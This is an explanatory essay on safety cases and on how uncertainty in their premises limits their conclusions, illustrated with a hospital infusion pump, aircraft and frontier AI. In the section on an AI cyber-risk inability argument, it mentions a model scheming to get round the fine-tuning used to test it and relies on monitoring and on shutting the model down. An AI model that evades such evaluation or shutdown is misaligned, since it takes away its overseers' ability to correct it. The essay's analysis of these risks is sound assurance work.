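# Safety cases with uncertain premises: shown safe versus not shown unsafe

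## What a safety case claims, and the two conclusions it can reach

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. In the United Kingdom, the operators of nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and military aircraft have to write safety cases, and a regulator or a senior decision-maker reads them before the plant runs or the aircraft flies. The argument supports one conclusion, called the top-level claim. Its premises are lower claims, assumptions, and evidence such as test reports.

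The premises of a safety case are almost never certain. A test may have missed a fault, or an engineer may have overlooked a hazard. So a reader has to judge whether the argument shows that the system is safe or only that nobody has found it to be dangerous. The second conclusion is much weaker, but it is easy to mistake for the first.

The usual definition of a safety case comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), a standard for British defence contractors. A safety case is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", and it must make "a compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe". The claim covers only a named application and environment. Most later writers, including those on AI, quote or paraphrase this definition.

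### Where the practice comes from

British safety law used to consist mainly of detailed rules, which regulators wrote after accidents to prevent more of them, and a firm could claim to be safe by following the rules. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates UK military flying, describes the shift away from this approach. The Nuclear Installations Act of 1965 set up a licensing regime that required operators to produce safety cases. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 then set general goals for all industries and left firms to work out how to meet them. On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry led to the 1992 regulations that brought safety cases to the offshore industry.

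Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, points out that the people responsible for Piper Alpha and the Clapham rail disaster had failed to demonstrate that they had thought about safety systematically, although they were not ignorant of safety and standards did exist. Regulators responded by requiring operators to argue that they had thought about safety systematically.

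AI developers began to take up safety cases in 2024. That year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed them for the most capable general-purpose systems, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research programme. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both since written safety cases into their safety policies. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that under time pressure, and with AI systems now drafting documents, the existence of a safety case may no longer prove that anybody understands the system. Kelly raised a similar concern two decades earlier, that a firm can have a document called "the Safety Case" that contains no compelling argument.

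### The parts, in a small example

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues outline a safety case with a top-level claim, a claim for each hazard, evidence, and an assumption about the list of hazards. The example below applies this outline to an imaginary hospital pump that drips a painkiller into a patient's vein. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Content |
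|---|---|
| Top-level claim | Over five years of use on hospital wards, the pump will seriously injure a patient less than once per million hours of running. |
| Claim 1 | Overdoses from the pump cause serious injury less than once per two million hours. |
| Claim 2 | Air bubbles from the pump cause serious injury less than once per two million hours. |
| Evidence | Test results for the dose limiter (claim 1) and for the bubble detector (claim 2). |
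| Assumption | Overdose and air bubbles are the only ways in which the pump can seriously injure a patient. |

The argument is the reasoning that connects these rows. If each hazard causes fewer than half an injury per million hours, and there are no other hazards, then the total stays below one. Without this step, the test results would not support the safety claim. Kelly complained that the real safety cases he had reviewed often had hundreds of pages of analysis but left the reader to guess how any of it bore on safety. He thinks an argument without evidence is just as bad, because it is unfounded.

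The whole argument depends on the assumption, and no test in the table supports it. The Ministry of Defence's *Project-Oriented Environmental and Safety Management System Manual* (2007) defines an assumption as an assertion used without proof, "although justification may be required". In the Military Aviation Authority's worked example, the claim that flying orders protect against the hazards likewise assumes that all credible hazards have been identified, and the manual calls for a justification elsewhere in the safety case.

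### Safe enough, for what, and for how long

The top-level claim about the pump specifies a rate, a place and a number of years, and it would be too vague to argue about if any of them were missing.

The rate is the tolerance, the highest level of risk that anyone will accept, fixed in advance. A safety case needs one because, as Kelly puts it, absolute safety is unobtainable. For AI, Buhl and colleagues sketch a tolerance in which a system poses unacceptable risk if its yearly probability of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is one in ten million or higher. They offer the figure as an illustration and do not claim that anyone can yet measure an AI system against it. The Ministry of Defence has a more elaborate scheme, in which some risks are unacceptable outside exceptional circumstances and others are low enough to accept as they stand. Risks between these two levels are under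 the limit, but a contractor must still reduce them unless it shows that further reduction would cost far more than it was worth.

The use matters because almost anything is dangerous if misused. Kelly gives the example of a house-brick, which nobody could argue is safe in general. Likewise, the pump's tests are little evidence of how it would behave in a helicopter.

The claim must also state the period it covers, because systems and their surroundings change. Pumps wear out, and an AI model can become more capable after release when users find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues therefore allows for one year of such improvements and requires a new safety case once the improvements have used up that allowance.

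### Three verdicts

Let S be the statement that the system's risk is below the tolerance for the stated use and period, and let not-S be the statement that it is above. (Exact equality makes no practical difference.) One of these is true of the pump whether or not anyone has checked, but the verdict depends on the evidence. The system is shown safe if the evidence justifies S at a stated confidence, shown unsafe if it justifies not-S at a stated confidence, and undecided otherwise.

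| Verdict | Does the evidence justify S? | Does the evidence justify not-S? | Is the system "not shown unsafe"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown safe | Yes | No | Yes |
| Undecided | No | No | Yes |
| Shown unsafe | No | Yes | No |

Ordinary usage and the defence standard both blur the difference between being safe and being shown safe. The Ministry of Defence defines "safe" as meaning that somebody has *demonstrated* that the risk is low enough, so a harmless but untested pump does not count as safe. That definition is sensible for a buyer of weapons, but it helps to separate the fact from the demonstration when working out which conclusions follow from which premises.

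The last column of the table is the important one. "Not shown unsafe" covers two very different situations, a system with good evidence behind it and a system about which nobody knows enough. The trouble comes from the position of the word "not". To say that a pump is *shown not unsafe* is to assert a proof of S. To say that it is *not shown unsafe* is only to deny that there is a proof of not-S. ("Proof" here means sufficient evidence at the required confidence, nothing as strict as mathematics.) In symbols:

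- Proved(S) implies not Proved(not-S).
- Not Proved(not-S) does not imply Proved(S).

The first line holds because consistent evidence that proves S cannot also prove not-S. The second line is not an implication because the evidence may prove neither.

The evidence must be consistent. A manufacturer may have both clean bench tests and a run of injury reports from hospital wards, and either set of evidence could look like proof on its own. When data from use may refute the safety case, the Ministry of Defence requires the contractor to investigate, and to fix the system if the refutation stands. Until the contractor has done so, "undecided" is the fair verdict.

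A safety case can also fail without showing that the system is unsafe. Suppose an engineer notices that the pump's battery might catch fire. The assumption that there are only two hazards is then false, so the argument no longer supports the top-level claim. But the battery may be so reliable that the pump still easily meets its tolerance. Showing that the pump is unsafe would require evidence that its injury rate is too high, which a gap in the safety argument doesn't provide.

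*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses a formal system with much the same structure. It splits an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* observations in favour of the claim and *s* against it, and the usual setting for a yes-or-no question, the shares are *r*/(*r*+*s*+2), *s*/(*r*+*s*+2) and 2/(*r*+*s*+2). Eighteen favourable observations and none against give 0.9 belief, no disbelief and 0.1 uncertainty. With no observations, uncertainty is 1 and disbelief is still zero. Disbelief is therefore the same for a pump that has passed every test and one that has never been tested.

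It therefore matters how a "not shown unsafe" conclusion was reached, since the easiest way to reach one is not to look for problems. Feakins and colleagues accuse much of the AI work on safety cases of something close to this. In their reading, it presents a system as safe because the developer could not find problems with it at release. They object that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". This is a little unfair as a criticism of the definitions in this literature, since Buhl and colleagues explicitly ask for an argument that the system is safe enough. It is a stronger criticism of the evidence that AI developers actually have. Failing to find a problem can support S only with the further premise that the search would probably have found a problem had there been one.

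### Doubt about the world and doubt about the argument

Suppose the pump's true rate of serious injury is one per two million hours, well within the tolerance. A thousand pumps running day and night still have about an 8 per cent chance of seriously injuring someone in their first week. This is uncertainty about the world, about whether a failure will occur. The top-level claim already allows for it, because the claim is about how often injuries happen and does not rule them out. An injury in that first week would be some evidence against the claim but would not refute it.

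Uncertainty about the argument is the possibility that a premise is false or that a step does not follow. In either case, the figure of one per two million hours may never have been right. Hawkins and colleagues list ways software testing can mislead: the tests cover too little, the testers do not follow the procedure, they test a different version by accident, or something corrupts the results before anyone analyses them. The risk figure does not account for any of these problems, so it can be very small even when it rests on a false premise.

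A careful conclusion states the level of risk and how much confidence the evidence gives in it. "Less than one injury per million hours" is a level of risk. The confidence is how strongly the tests, the hazard list and the reasoning support that statement, and a reader cannot work it out from the rate.

Hawkins and colleagues propose writing two separate documents, a safety argument that deals only with hazards and their controls, and a confidence argument that explains why anyone should believe the safety argument. Mixing the two, they say, produces large, rambling arguments in which weaknesses are easy to miss. The confidence argument would also have to list the remaining gaps in knowledge and explain why they are tolerable. Filling a gap could strengthen or weaken the safety argument. For example, if nobody has checked some software for infinite loops, the check might support the claim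 that the program always returns an answer, or it might find a loop. Hawkins and colleagues keep this reasoning qualitative and leave it to others to quantify the doubt.

### Two errors, and who loses when nothing is shown

Even when the verdict is "undecided", a hospital must either buy the pump or not. It therefore risks either accepting an unsafe system, which injures patients, or rejecting a safe one. Rejecting a safe system also harms patients, though the harm is harder to see, because those who would have done better with the new pump keep using the old one.

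The burden of proof determines which side loses if nothing is shown. If it lies on the developer, only systems shown safe go into use. If it lies on the objector, every system goes into use unless someone has shown it unsafe. The choice between these rules matters only for systems that have been shown neither safe nor unsafe. Suppose there are ten such pumps, of which eight are in fact safe and two are not. With the burden on the developer, all ten stay out of the wards, which is a mistake for the eight safe pumps. With the burden on the objector, all ten go in, which is a mistake for the two unsafe ones. Which outcome is worse depends on how much harm the two unsafe pumps could do and how much good the eight safe ones would do, so comparing the number of mistakes is not enough.

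Safety-case practice puts the burden of proof on the developer or operator. The Military Aviation Authority compares a safety case to a defence lawyer's argument in a criminal trial, which is also built from evidence, except that a defendant is presumed innocent and an aircraft is not presumed safe. Buhl and colleagues apply the same principle to AI, asking readers to assume that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise. Regulators, courts and companies sometimes place the burden elsewhere.

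The amount of evidence needed to meet the burden of proof is also a choice. Requiring higher confidence moves systems from "shown safe" and "shown unsafe" to "undecided", so under a stricter standard, more decisions depend on which side has the burden of proof. The Ministry of Defence asks for more and better evidence when a system is riskier, more complex or less familiar.

A developer who carries the burden of proof will be tempted to build the argument from whatever documents already exist. The Military Aviation Authority calls the result an "apologetic" safety case, "the best argument we can create from the evidence we have", and sees a particular danger of it when the aircraft is already flying or nearly finished. The best available argument may still fail to prove the top-level claim, which leaves the aircraft's safety undecided.

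## How doubt about the premises reaches the conclusion

An engineer can be fairly sure of every premise in a safety case and still have little reason to be sure of its conclusion, because small doubts add up. We can see how quickly they add up by treating confidence as a probability. We start with valid arguments, the best kind, in which the conclusion must be true if all the premises are.

### Adding up the doubts

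If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one premise is false too. The conclusion is therefore no more likely to be false than it is that some premise is false. And the probability that some premise is false is at most the sum of the separate probabilities for each premise, because adding them counts overlapping cases more than once and leaves no case out. If the doubt about a claim is one minus the confidence in it, then for a conclusion C and premises P₁ to Pₙ:

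doubt(C) ≤ doubt(P₁) + doubt(P₂) + … + doubt(Pₙ)

Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, takes this result from Ernest Adams's work on the logic of uncertain premises. (An assurance case is like a safety case, but its top-level claim may also concern other properties, such as security.) The bound holds whether or not the premises are related.

A second rule gives a higher figure but needs a stronger assumption. If the premises are independent, so that learning whether one is true doesn't change the probability of the others, then the probability that all of them are true is the product of their probabilities. The conclusion is at least that probable. The table compares the two rules. The third row is a new calculation and the others are Rushby's.

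| Premises | Confidence in each | Lower limit from adding doubts | Product, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 95% | 50% | 60% |
| 20 | 95% | 0% | 36% |
| 100 | 99% | 0% | 37% |
| 10 | 99% for nine, 50% for one | 41% | 46% |

If twenty premises are each 95 per cent likely, the probability that all of them are true can be anywhere from 0 to 95 per cent, depending on how they are related. Suppose the premises are that a fair twenty-sided die will not land on 1, that it will not land on 2, and so on up to 20. One of them is certain to be false, so the joint probability is 0. The joint probability rises to 95 per cent if the premises are either all true or all false, for instance because they all depend on the same measuring instrument. The figure of 36 per cent assumes that the premises are independent.

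Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, expect any reasonable estimate to lie between the results of the two rules. This is too pessimistic for premises with a common cause of failure, as the example of the measuring instrument shows. Their better defence of the product rule is that engineers usually judge each claim assuming the rest of the safety case is true. Multiplying the confidence in one premise by the confidence in the next *given the first*, and so on, gives the right joint probability without assuming independence.

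Both rules can leave little confidence in the conclusion of a large argument. Bloomfield and Rushby consider an argument in which every claim rests on four others, four levels deep, with 99 per cent confidence in each item at the bottom. The product rule leaves about 7 per cent confidence in the conclusion, and the sum of doubts leaves none. Confidence also drops sharply when one premise is weak. In Rushby's figures, lowering one of ten premises from 99 to 50 per cent reduces confidence in the conclusion more than lowering all ten to 95 per cent. He therefore suggests that anyone who reduces the evidence for a less critical system should do so evenly across the premises.

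These rules must use the probabilities of the premises given the evidence. It is not enough that the evidence makes a premise more likely than before. Rushby gives an example from the philosopher Branden Fitelson in which somebody draws a card and reports that it is an ace. The report raises the probability that the card is the ace of hearts from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4. The ace of hearts is red, but the report does not make the card any more likely to be red. In the same way, a test can make one premise of a safety case much more likely without making the top-level claim any more likely.

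### What the missing probability means

The hospital pump's safety case had three premises, one about overdoses, one about air bubbles, and the assumption that there are no other hazards. With 95 per cent confidence in each, the doubts add up to at most 15 per cent, which leaves at least 85 per cent confidence that the pump is safe enough. The 15 per cent is an upper limit on the probability that the pump is dangerous, not an estimate of it, because the pump may be safe even if a premise is false, as in the example of the battery.

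Suppose there is a 15 per cent probability that at least one premise is false, and that the pump would exceed its tolerance in one in five of those cases. Then the probability that it is unsafe is 0.15 × 0.2, or 3 per cent. But nothing in the safety case supports the figure of one in five, because its argument that the pump is safe applies only if the premises hold. A developer with the burden of proof can therefore claim at most an 85 per cent probability that the pump is safe, unless it adds an argument about the cases in which a premise fails.

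Bloomfield and Rushby ask why calculations like these give such low confidence in modern aircraft, which are very safe. They answer, in part, that the generic rules don't account for how aircraft work. A flight-control computer repeats its calculations many times a second, so it usually corrects a small error within a few cycles, and duplicate systems outvote a faulty one. An aircraft may therefore never crash even if a premise such as "the software contains no faults" is false.

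A low bound is therefore a reason to call a system undecided, not unsafe.

### Seven components of a safety case for AI

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied both rules to an argument about cyber attacks. They started from Goemans and colleagues' template for an inability argument, which holds that an AI system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. A developer can't test a model for types of attack that nobody has thought of yet, so part of the template relies on the developer noticing them after release and withdrawing the model in time. Barrett and colleagues filled in this part with hypothetical details and calculated the confidence in the claim that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline.

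The claim rests on seven components:

- Monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day.
- The developer revises the safety case within five days of the detection.
- It takes the model offline within one day of the top-level claim becoming false.
- These three steps follow each other without delay.
- Three further claims vouch for the evidence behind the three steps, for instance that a test of the shutdown procedure was representative of real conditions.

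For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assumed probabilities of 60, 90 and 80 per cent for the first three components, given their evidence, and further values for the other four. The product rule gave 20 per cent confidence in the seven-day claim. The sum-of-doubts rule gave a figure below zero, which they rounded up to zero.

Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target of 95 per cent. If every component has the same probability *p*, adding the doubts requires 7*p* − 6 = 0.95, so *p* must be 99.29 per cent. The product rule requires *p*⁷ = 0.95, so *p* must be 99.27 per cent. They think confidence of about 99.3 per cent would be extremely difficult to reach for any of these components. One component, for example, is a forecast that executives will follow their own emergency procedure and switch off a product that earns money. The seven components are also only a fragment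 of the safety case, and 95 per cent may be too low a target for a system that could do serious harm.

Barrett and colleagues tried using language models to supply the probabilities. They set up fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small and now dated OpenAI model, and gave them forty roles, such as economist or policy analyst. They followed the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. They stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the spread of the answers fell below ten percentage points. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers had since become known, the panel was better calibrated than the human forecasters, meaning that its probabilities matched the frequency of the outcomes more closely.

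The panel estimated how likely eight defeaters, specific reasons to doubt the template's argument, were to hold up. It did not estimate the inputs to the seven-component calculation. Seven of the estimates were between 62 and 73 per cent, including those for the worries that developers have an incentive not to shut a model down (67 per cent) and that serious attacks may stay secret (69 per cent). The panel put the eighth defeater, that a model might scheme to get round the fine-tuning used to test it, at 19 per cent.

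Barrett and colleagues ran the procedure ten times and count it in the procedure's favour that the estimates had standard deviations of only four to seven points. This shows that the figures are reproducible, but fifty copies of one model have the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes, whatever roles they play, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The calibration result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the panel avoided extreme probabilities, and a cautious forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative.

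The paper's caveats mostly concern the form of the argument. The calculation treats the components as independent, although the monitoring, the revision and the shutdown may all depend on the same budget and staff. It also treats every component as necessary, although a second line of support for a claim might raise the overall figure. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both rules, but the derivation above shows that the sum of doubts doesn't need it. A better account of the dependencies could therefore change the 20 per cent figure, but the bound of zero would still hold as long as the inputs didn't change.

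They also complain that both rules penalise thoroughness, since a developer who writes down a doubtful assumption gets a lower figure than a competitor who leaves it out. This is true, but the competitor's figure is wrong, because an unstated assumption is still a premise. The complaint is stronger when a developer replaces one large, doubtful step with several small, well-supported ones. Bloomfield and Rushby let analysts adjust the result by hand in such cases. This may give a more realistic estimate, but it is no longer a guaranteed lower limit.

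### When the argument itself may be flawed

The rules so far allow for false premises but take it for granted that the conclusion follows. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, deal with the possibility that something else has gone wrong, such as a slip in the arithmetic or a mistaken scientific theory. They have in mind reports that put a very low probability on a catastrophe. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the report's argument is sound. The report gives only the probability of X on the supposition that A is true. The probability that a decision-maker needs is:

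P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and that, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. For that reader, the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, so nearly all of the risk comes from the possibility that the report is mistaken.

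One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance that the report is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the leading ones do, and a paper can be seriously flawed without being retracted. They also cite studies finding that hospital staff get doses wrong about 1 or 2 per cent of the time, even though the sums are simple and a patient's life may depend on them. To make the estimate less of a guess, they consider separately whether an argument's theory is adequate, whether the model derived from it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft to a calculation error because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

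Ord and colleagues accept that, for ordinary probabilities, uncertainty works in both directions, so a flawed report might have overstated the risk. When the reported risk is one in a billion, though, almost any other figure would be higher. Correcting for possible flaws matters little when the reported risk is already large, since it might turn 10 per cent into 10.001 per cent.

The test case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Some people feared it might threaten humanity, for example because its collisions would create a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at a conference in Oxford put the probability of such a disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper compares this with a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the safety assessment contains an error, and concludes that the chance of error accounts for most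 of the upper bound on the risk.

The total risk of 1 in 100 is a ceiling, reached only if a flawed assessment would make disaster certain, and nobody has given a reason to believe that. The error rate is also doubtful. It comes from a study of statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, and Ord and colleagues note that most of the errors in it were rounding and transcription errors, which seldom overturn a paper. Still, if the assessment has a 1 in 100 chance of being flawed and a flaw would leave only a one in a million chance of disaster, the risk is about 10⁻⁸, which is tiny but 10³² times the physicist's figure. A single argument therefore cannot justify a figure like 10⁻⁴⁰, though none of this is evidence that the collider is dangerous.

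### Confidence is not the claimed level of risk

A figure such as "99.9 per cent" can be either a degree of confidence or a level of risk. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish being 99.9 per cent confident that a system has no critical faults from claiming that it works 99.9 per cent of the time. The second figure cannot be worked out from the first, because a system with a critical fault might fail every day or once in a century.

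Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright give a case from reliability engineering in which a safety case has both figures. An assessor is 99 per cent confident that a protection system will fail less than once in every 1,000 demands. This sounds like a guarantee that the risk is about 1 in 1,000 at worst. But it leaves open what happens in the remaining 1 per cent of cases, and if the system were certain to fail in those, the expected probability of failure could be as high as

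0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01099

or about 1 in 91. If the system would instead fail once in 100 demands in those cases, the same sum gives about 1 in 900. The assessor's statement is compatible with both results, which differ by a factor of ten.

The assessor can narrow this gap by finding evidence about how bad things would be if the claim were false, or by aiming for a stricter claim with higher confidence. Being 99.91 per cent confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 10,000 would keep the expected failure probability below 1 in 1,000 even in the worst case. That requires about a tenth of the doubt and a tenth of the claimed failure rate.

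But stricter claims are harder to support. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that an AI system poses no cyber risk at all with the claim that the probability of losses above a stated sum is at most a stated percentage. A developer may have much more confidence in the second claim, which is also more useful because a reader can compare it with a risk tolerance.

### What a second line of argument adds

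Adding a premise to an argument can only lower the bound on its conclusion, while adding a separate argument for the same conclusion can raise it. Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche (2015), in *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment*, call the first kind of support complementary and the second alternative. The claims about overdoses and air bubbles are complementary because the pump has to be safe in both respects. Testing software and proving mathematically that it meets its specification are alternative support for the claim that it works. If testing alone would justify 50 per cent confidence and the proof alone 75 per cent, the paper's formula gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.25, or 87.5 per cent, for the two together.

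That formula treats the two lines of argument as independent, as does the usual case for adding a second one. If each of two independent arguments has a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1 per cent. Ord and colleagues recommend adding a second independent argument to reduce the part of the risk that comes from mistakes.

The gain is much smaller if the arguments share an assumption. Suppose half of each argument's 10 per cent chance of being flawed comes from a common premise, which has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and the rest is independent. The chance that both arguments are flawed is then about 5.3 per cent. A third argument with the same premise would lower it only to about 5.0 per cent, and no number of further arguments could lower it below 5 per cent.

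Rushby works through a realistic version with software testing and mathematical proof. These are very different methods, but engineers derive both from the same specification. The proof shows that the software meets the specification, and the testers use the specification to decide which outputs are correct. In his illustrative figures, the testers' standard for judging outputs is right 95 per cent of the time if the specification is correct and 2 per cent of the time if it is not. Faulty software passes the tests 5 per cent of the time under a correct standard and 30 per cent of the time under an incorrect one. Faulty software therefore has about a 6 per cent chance of passing when the specification is correct. The chance rises to about 30 per cent when the specification is wrong, which is also when the proof is misleading.

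Checking the shared premise can therefore be better than adding another argument. Rushby gives the specification a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and considers a review that a correct specification passes 99 per cent of the time and a wrong one 20 per cent of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, passing the review lowers the chance that the specification is wrong to about 0.2 per cent.

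Barrett and colleagues, following Bloomfield and Rushby, give a general measure of how much a second piece of evidence, E₂, adds to a first, E₁:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The right-hand side is large when E₂ would be expected if the claim C were true but would surprise someone who knew only E₁. Suppose a developer looks for new cyber attacks in criminals' online chat groups and in reports from companies' security teams. The second source adds evidence only to the extent that it picks up attacks the first one misses.

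### Belief and plausibility

Ordinary probability divides the total between "safe" and "unsafe". If the probability that a pump is safe is 70 per cent, the probability that it is unsafe must be 30 per cent, even if no one has evidence of danger. Belief functions, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, leave part of the total uncommitted. This part resembles the share for uncertainty in the formal system of Herd and colleagues. Guiochet and colleagues use the example of an indicator light, with 0.2 of the total committed to "on", 0.5 to "off" and 0.3 to neither.

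The theory gives each claim two measures, belief and plausibility. Belief is the share committed to the claim, and plausibility is one minus the belief in its opposite. For the light, the belief that it is on is 0.2 and the plausibility is 0.5. For a system's safety, belief measures how far the evidence goes towards showing that the system is safe, and plausibility measures how far it falls short of showing that the system is unsafe. If the required confidence is 95 per cent, a system is shown safe when belief in its safety reaches 0.95 and shown unsafe when the plausibility of its safety drops to 0.05 or less.

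Suppose a test laboratory's report commits 0.70 to "the pump is safe" and 0.05 to "the pump is unsafe", leaving 0.25 uncommitted. Belief in safety is 0.70, and the plausibility of safety is 0.95. The hospital then learns that the laboratory is not entirely reliable and decides to trust it only 80 per cent. One simple way to allow for this is to multiply both committed shares by 0.8 and add the remainder to the uncommitted share. The other rows of the table apply the same rule with different levels of trust.

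| Trust in the laboratory | Safe | Unsafe | Uncommitted | Belief in safety | Plausibility of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.025 | 0.625 | 0.35 | 0.975 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

As trust in the laboratory falls, belief in safety falls from 0.70 to 0.56 and eventually to zero, but the plausibility of safety rises from 0.95 to 0.96 and eventually to 1, because an unreliable laboratory provides weak evidence of danger as well as of safety. A manufacturer who only has to avoid having the pump shown unsafe therefore does better with an unreliable laboratory than with a reliable one, and does best with one that nobody believes. A manufacturer who has to show that the pump is safe has the opposite incentive.

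Guiochet and colleagues assume that the evidence in a safety case cannot be false, so they set disbelief to zero throughout and leave plausibility out of their model. This simplification is reasonable for finding the weak points in a favourable argument. But with disbelief fixed at zero, the plausibility of safety is always 1, so no evidence of danger could change the verdict.

Herd and colleagues turn these shares back into a single probability by dividing up the uncommitted part according to a base rate, the probability one would give the claim before seeing any evidence. The result is the belief plus the base rate times the uncertainty. For the laboratory trusted at 80 per cent, a base rate of 0.5 gives 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.40, or 0.76. A base rate of 0 gives 0.56, which is the belief, and a base rate of 1 gives 0.96, which is the plausibility. When evidence is scarce, choosing the base rate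 therefore has much the same effect as choosing who carries the burden of proof, but it is a much less visible choice.

### Do the numbers mean anything?

The arithmetic above is sound, but its results are only as good as the probabilities people put into it, and the more elaborate methods have problems too. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined twelve methods for quantifying confidence in safety cases. According to Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, Graydon and Holloway reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed the safety cases and checked whether the confidence changed as it should. For every method whose examples they reproduced, they found at least one change that led to an unrealistic result. In some methods, confidence in the conclusion could stay rather high even when a crucial premise was known to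 be false.

Nešić and colleagues trace these failures to several causes. None of the methods defines what it means for a claim to be true or for evidence to support it, so two experts who both write "0.9" may mean different things. The rules for combining belief functions can give strange results when applied to many beliefs. Other methods use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of which claims depend on which, with a table of probabilities for each claim. These methods require someone to estimate how likely the conclusion is when a premise is false, which Nešić and colleagues consider difficult at best and usually impossible to do reliably.

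Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods "require further validation" before anyone recommends them for deciding whether to field a critical system. They observed that the methods' inventors usually illustrate them with examples and seldom test them by experiment or against historical cases. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively.

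Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their approach escapes the criticism because they calculate confidence only after reviewers have judged the argument valid and its evidence sufficient, and because their rules are conservative. This review does rule out high confidence in an argument with a premise known to be false. It doesn't show that the numbers are accurate, and Bloomfield and Rushby don't really claim that it does. They warn that different assessors may give very different figures for the same evidence, and they recommend using the results mainly to compare arguments and find weak spots. That is a sensible use, but it means a final figure of, say, 96 per cent can't settle whether a system has met a 95 per cent standard.

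Nešić and colleagues calculate only a lower limit on belief, so they don't have to estimate what happens when a premise is false. They report that their method behaves as expected under the changes that made earlier methods fail. This is encouraging, but it isn't an independent test, because they designed the method with those failures in mind. They also go too far in saying that the possibility of a true conclusion with a false premise has no practical relevance. Although it can be ignored when calculating a lower limit, it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know how likely the system is to be dangerous.

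In more recent work, Herd and colleagues try to define precisely what each part of an argument means in the calculation. They assign an opinion to each claim, assumption and piece of evidence, and a rule for combining opinions to each link between them. A link from a premise to a conclusion needs two further opinions about the conclusion, one for if the premise is true and one for if it is false. An assumption stays attached to the claims that depend on it until the analyst decides to include its uncertainty in the total. The analyst then marks it as used to avoid counting the same doubt twice.

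The system also has separate rules for evidence from independent sources and evidence from overlapping sources. For example, a test report with 18 favourable results and no failures gives a belief of 0.90. If two such reports are independent, the analyst adds their results, and 36 favourable results give a belief of about 0.95. If both reports describe the same 18 tests, the analyst averages them and the belief stays at 0.90. Adding the results in that case would raise the belief without any new evidence. The calculation can't detect this mistake, so the analyst has to know where the evidence came from.

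This is more transparent than a method that leaves such choices unstated, but it doesn't answer Graydon and Holloway's objection. Herd and colleagues illustrate their approach with a simple example, as the inventors of the earlier methods did. To apply their rule for links, an analyst must also estimate the probability that the conclusion is true if the premise is false, which Nešić and colleagues thought nobody could do reliably. An analyst who has no idea can at least enter complete uncertainty, and the conclusion then reflects that uncertainty instead of a made-up number.

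## Looking for objections: defeaters, counter-arguments and reviewers

Another way to judge a safety case is to look for objections to it and see whether its authors can answer them. On this view, the conclusion is justified if the argument withstands criticism, and reviewers don't have to assign probabilities. Such an objection is called a "defeater", a term that comes from the philosopher John Pollock.

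### Eliminating doubts

Eliminative argumentation builds a safety case by answering defeaters, which are reasons for doubting a claim. *Eliminative Induction*, by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, takes the idea from Francis Bacon, who thought that scientists should establish a theory by refuting reasons it might be false. In their version, engineers are justified in believing a claim only to the extent that they have eliminated its defeaters. A successful test therefore supports a claim only if someone can say which doubt it removes.

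They distinguish three kinds of defeater, using the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird:

- A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to the claim, such as that Tweety is a penguin.
- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. Perhaps Tweety is actually a bat.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason why the conclusion may not follow even if the evidence is right. Tweety may belong to a species that flies but be too young to do so.

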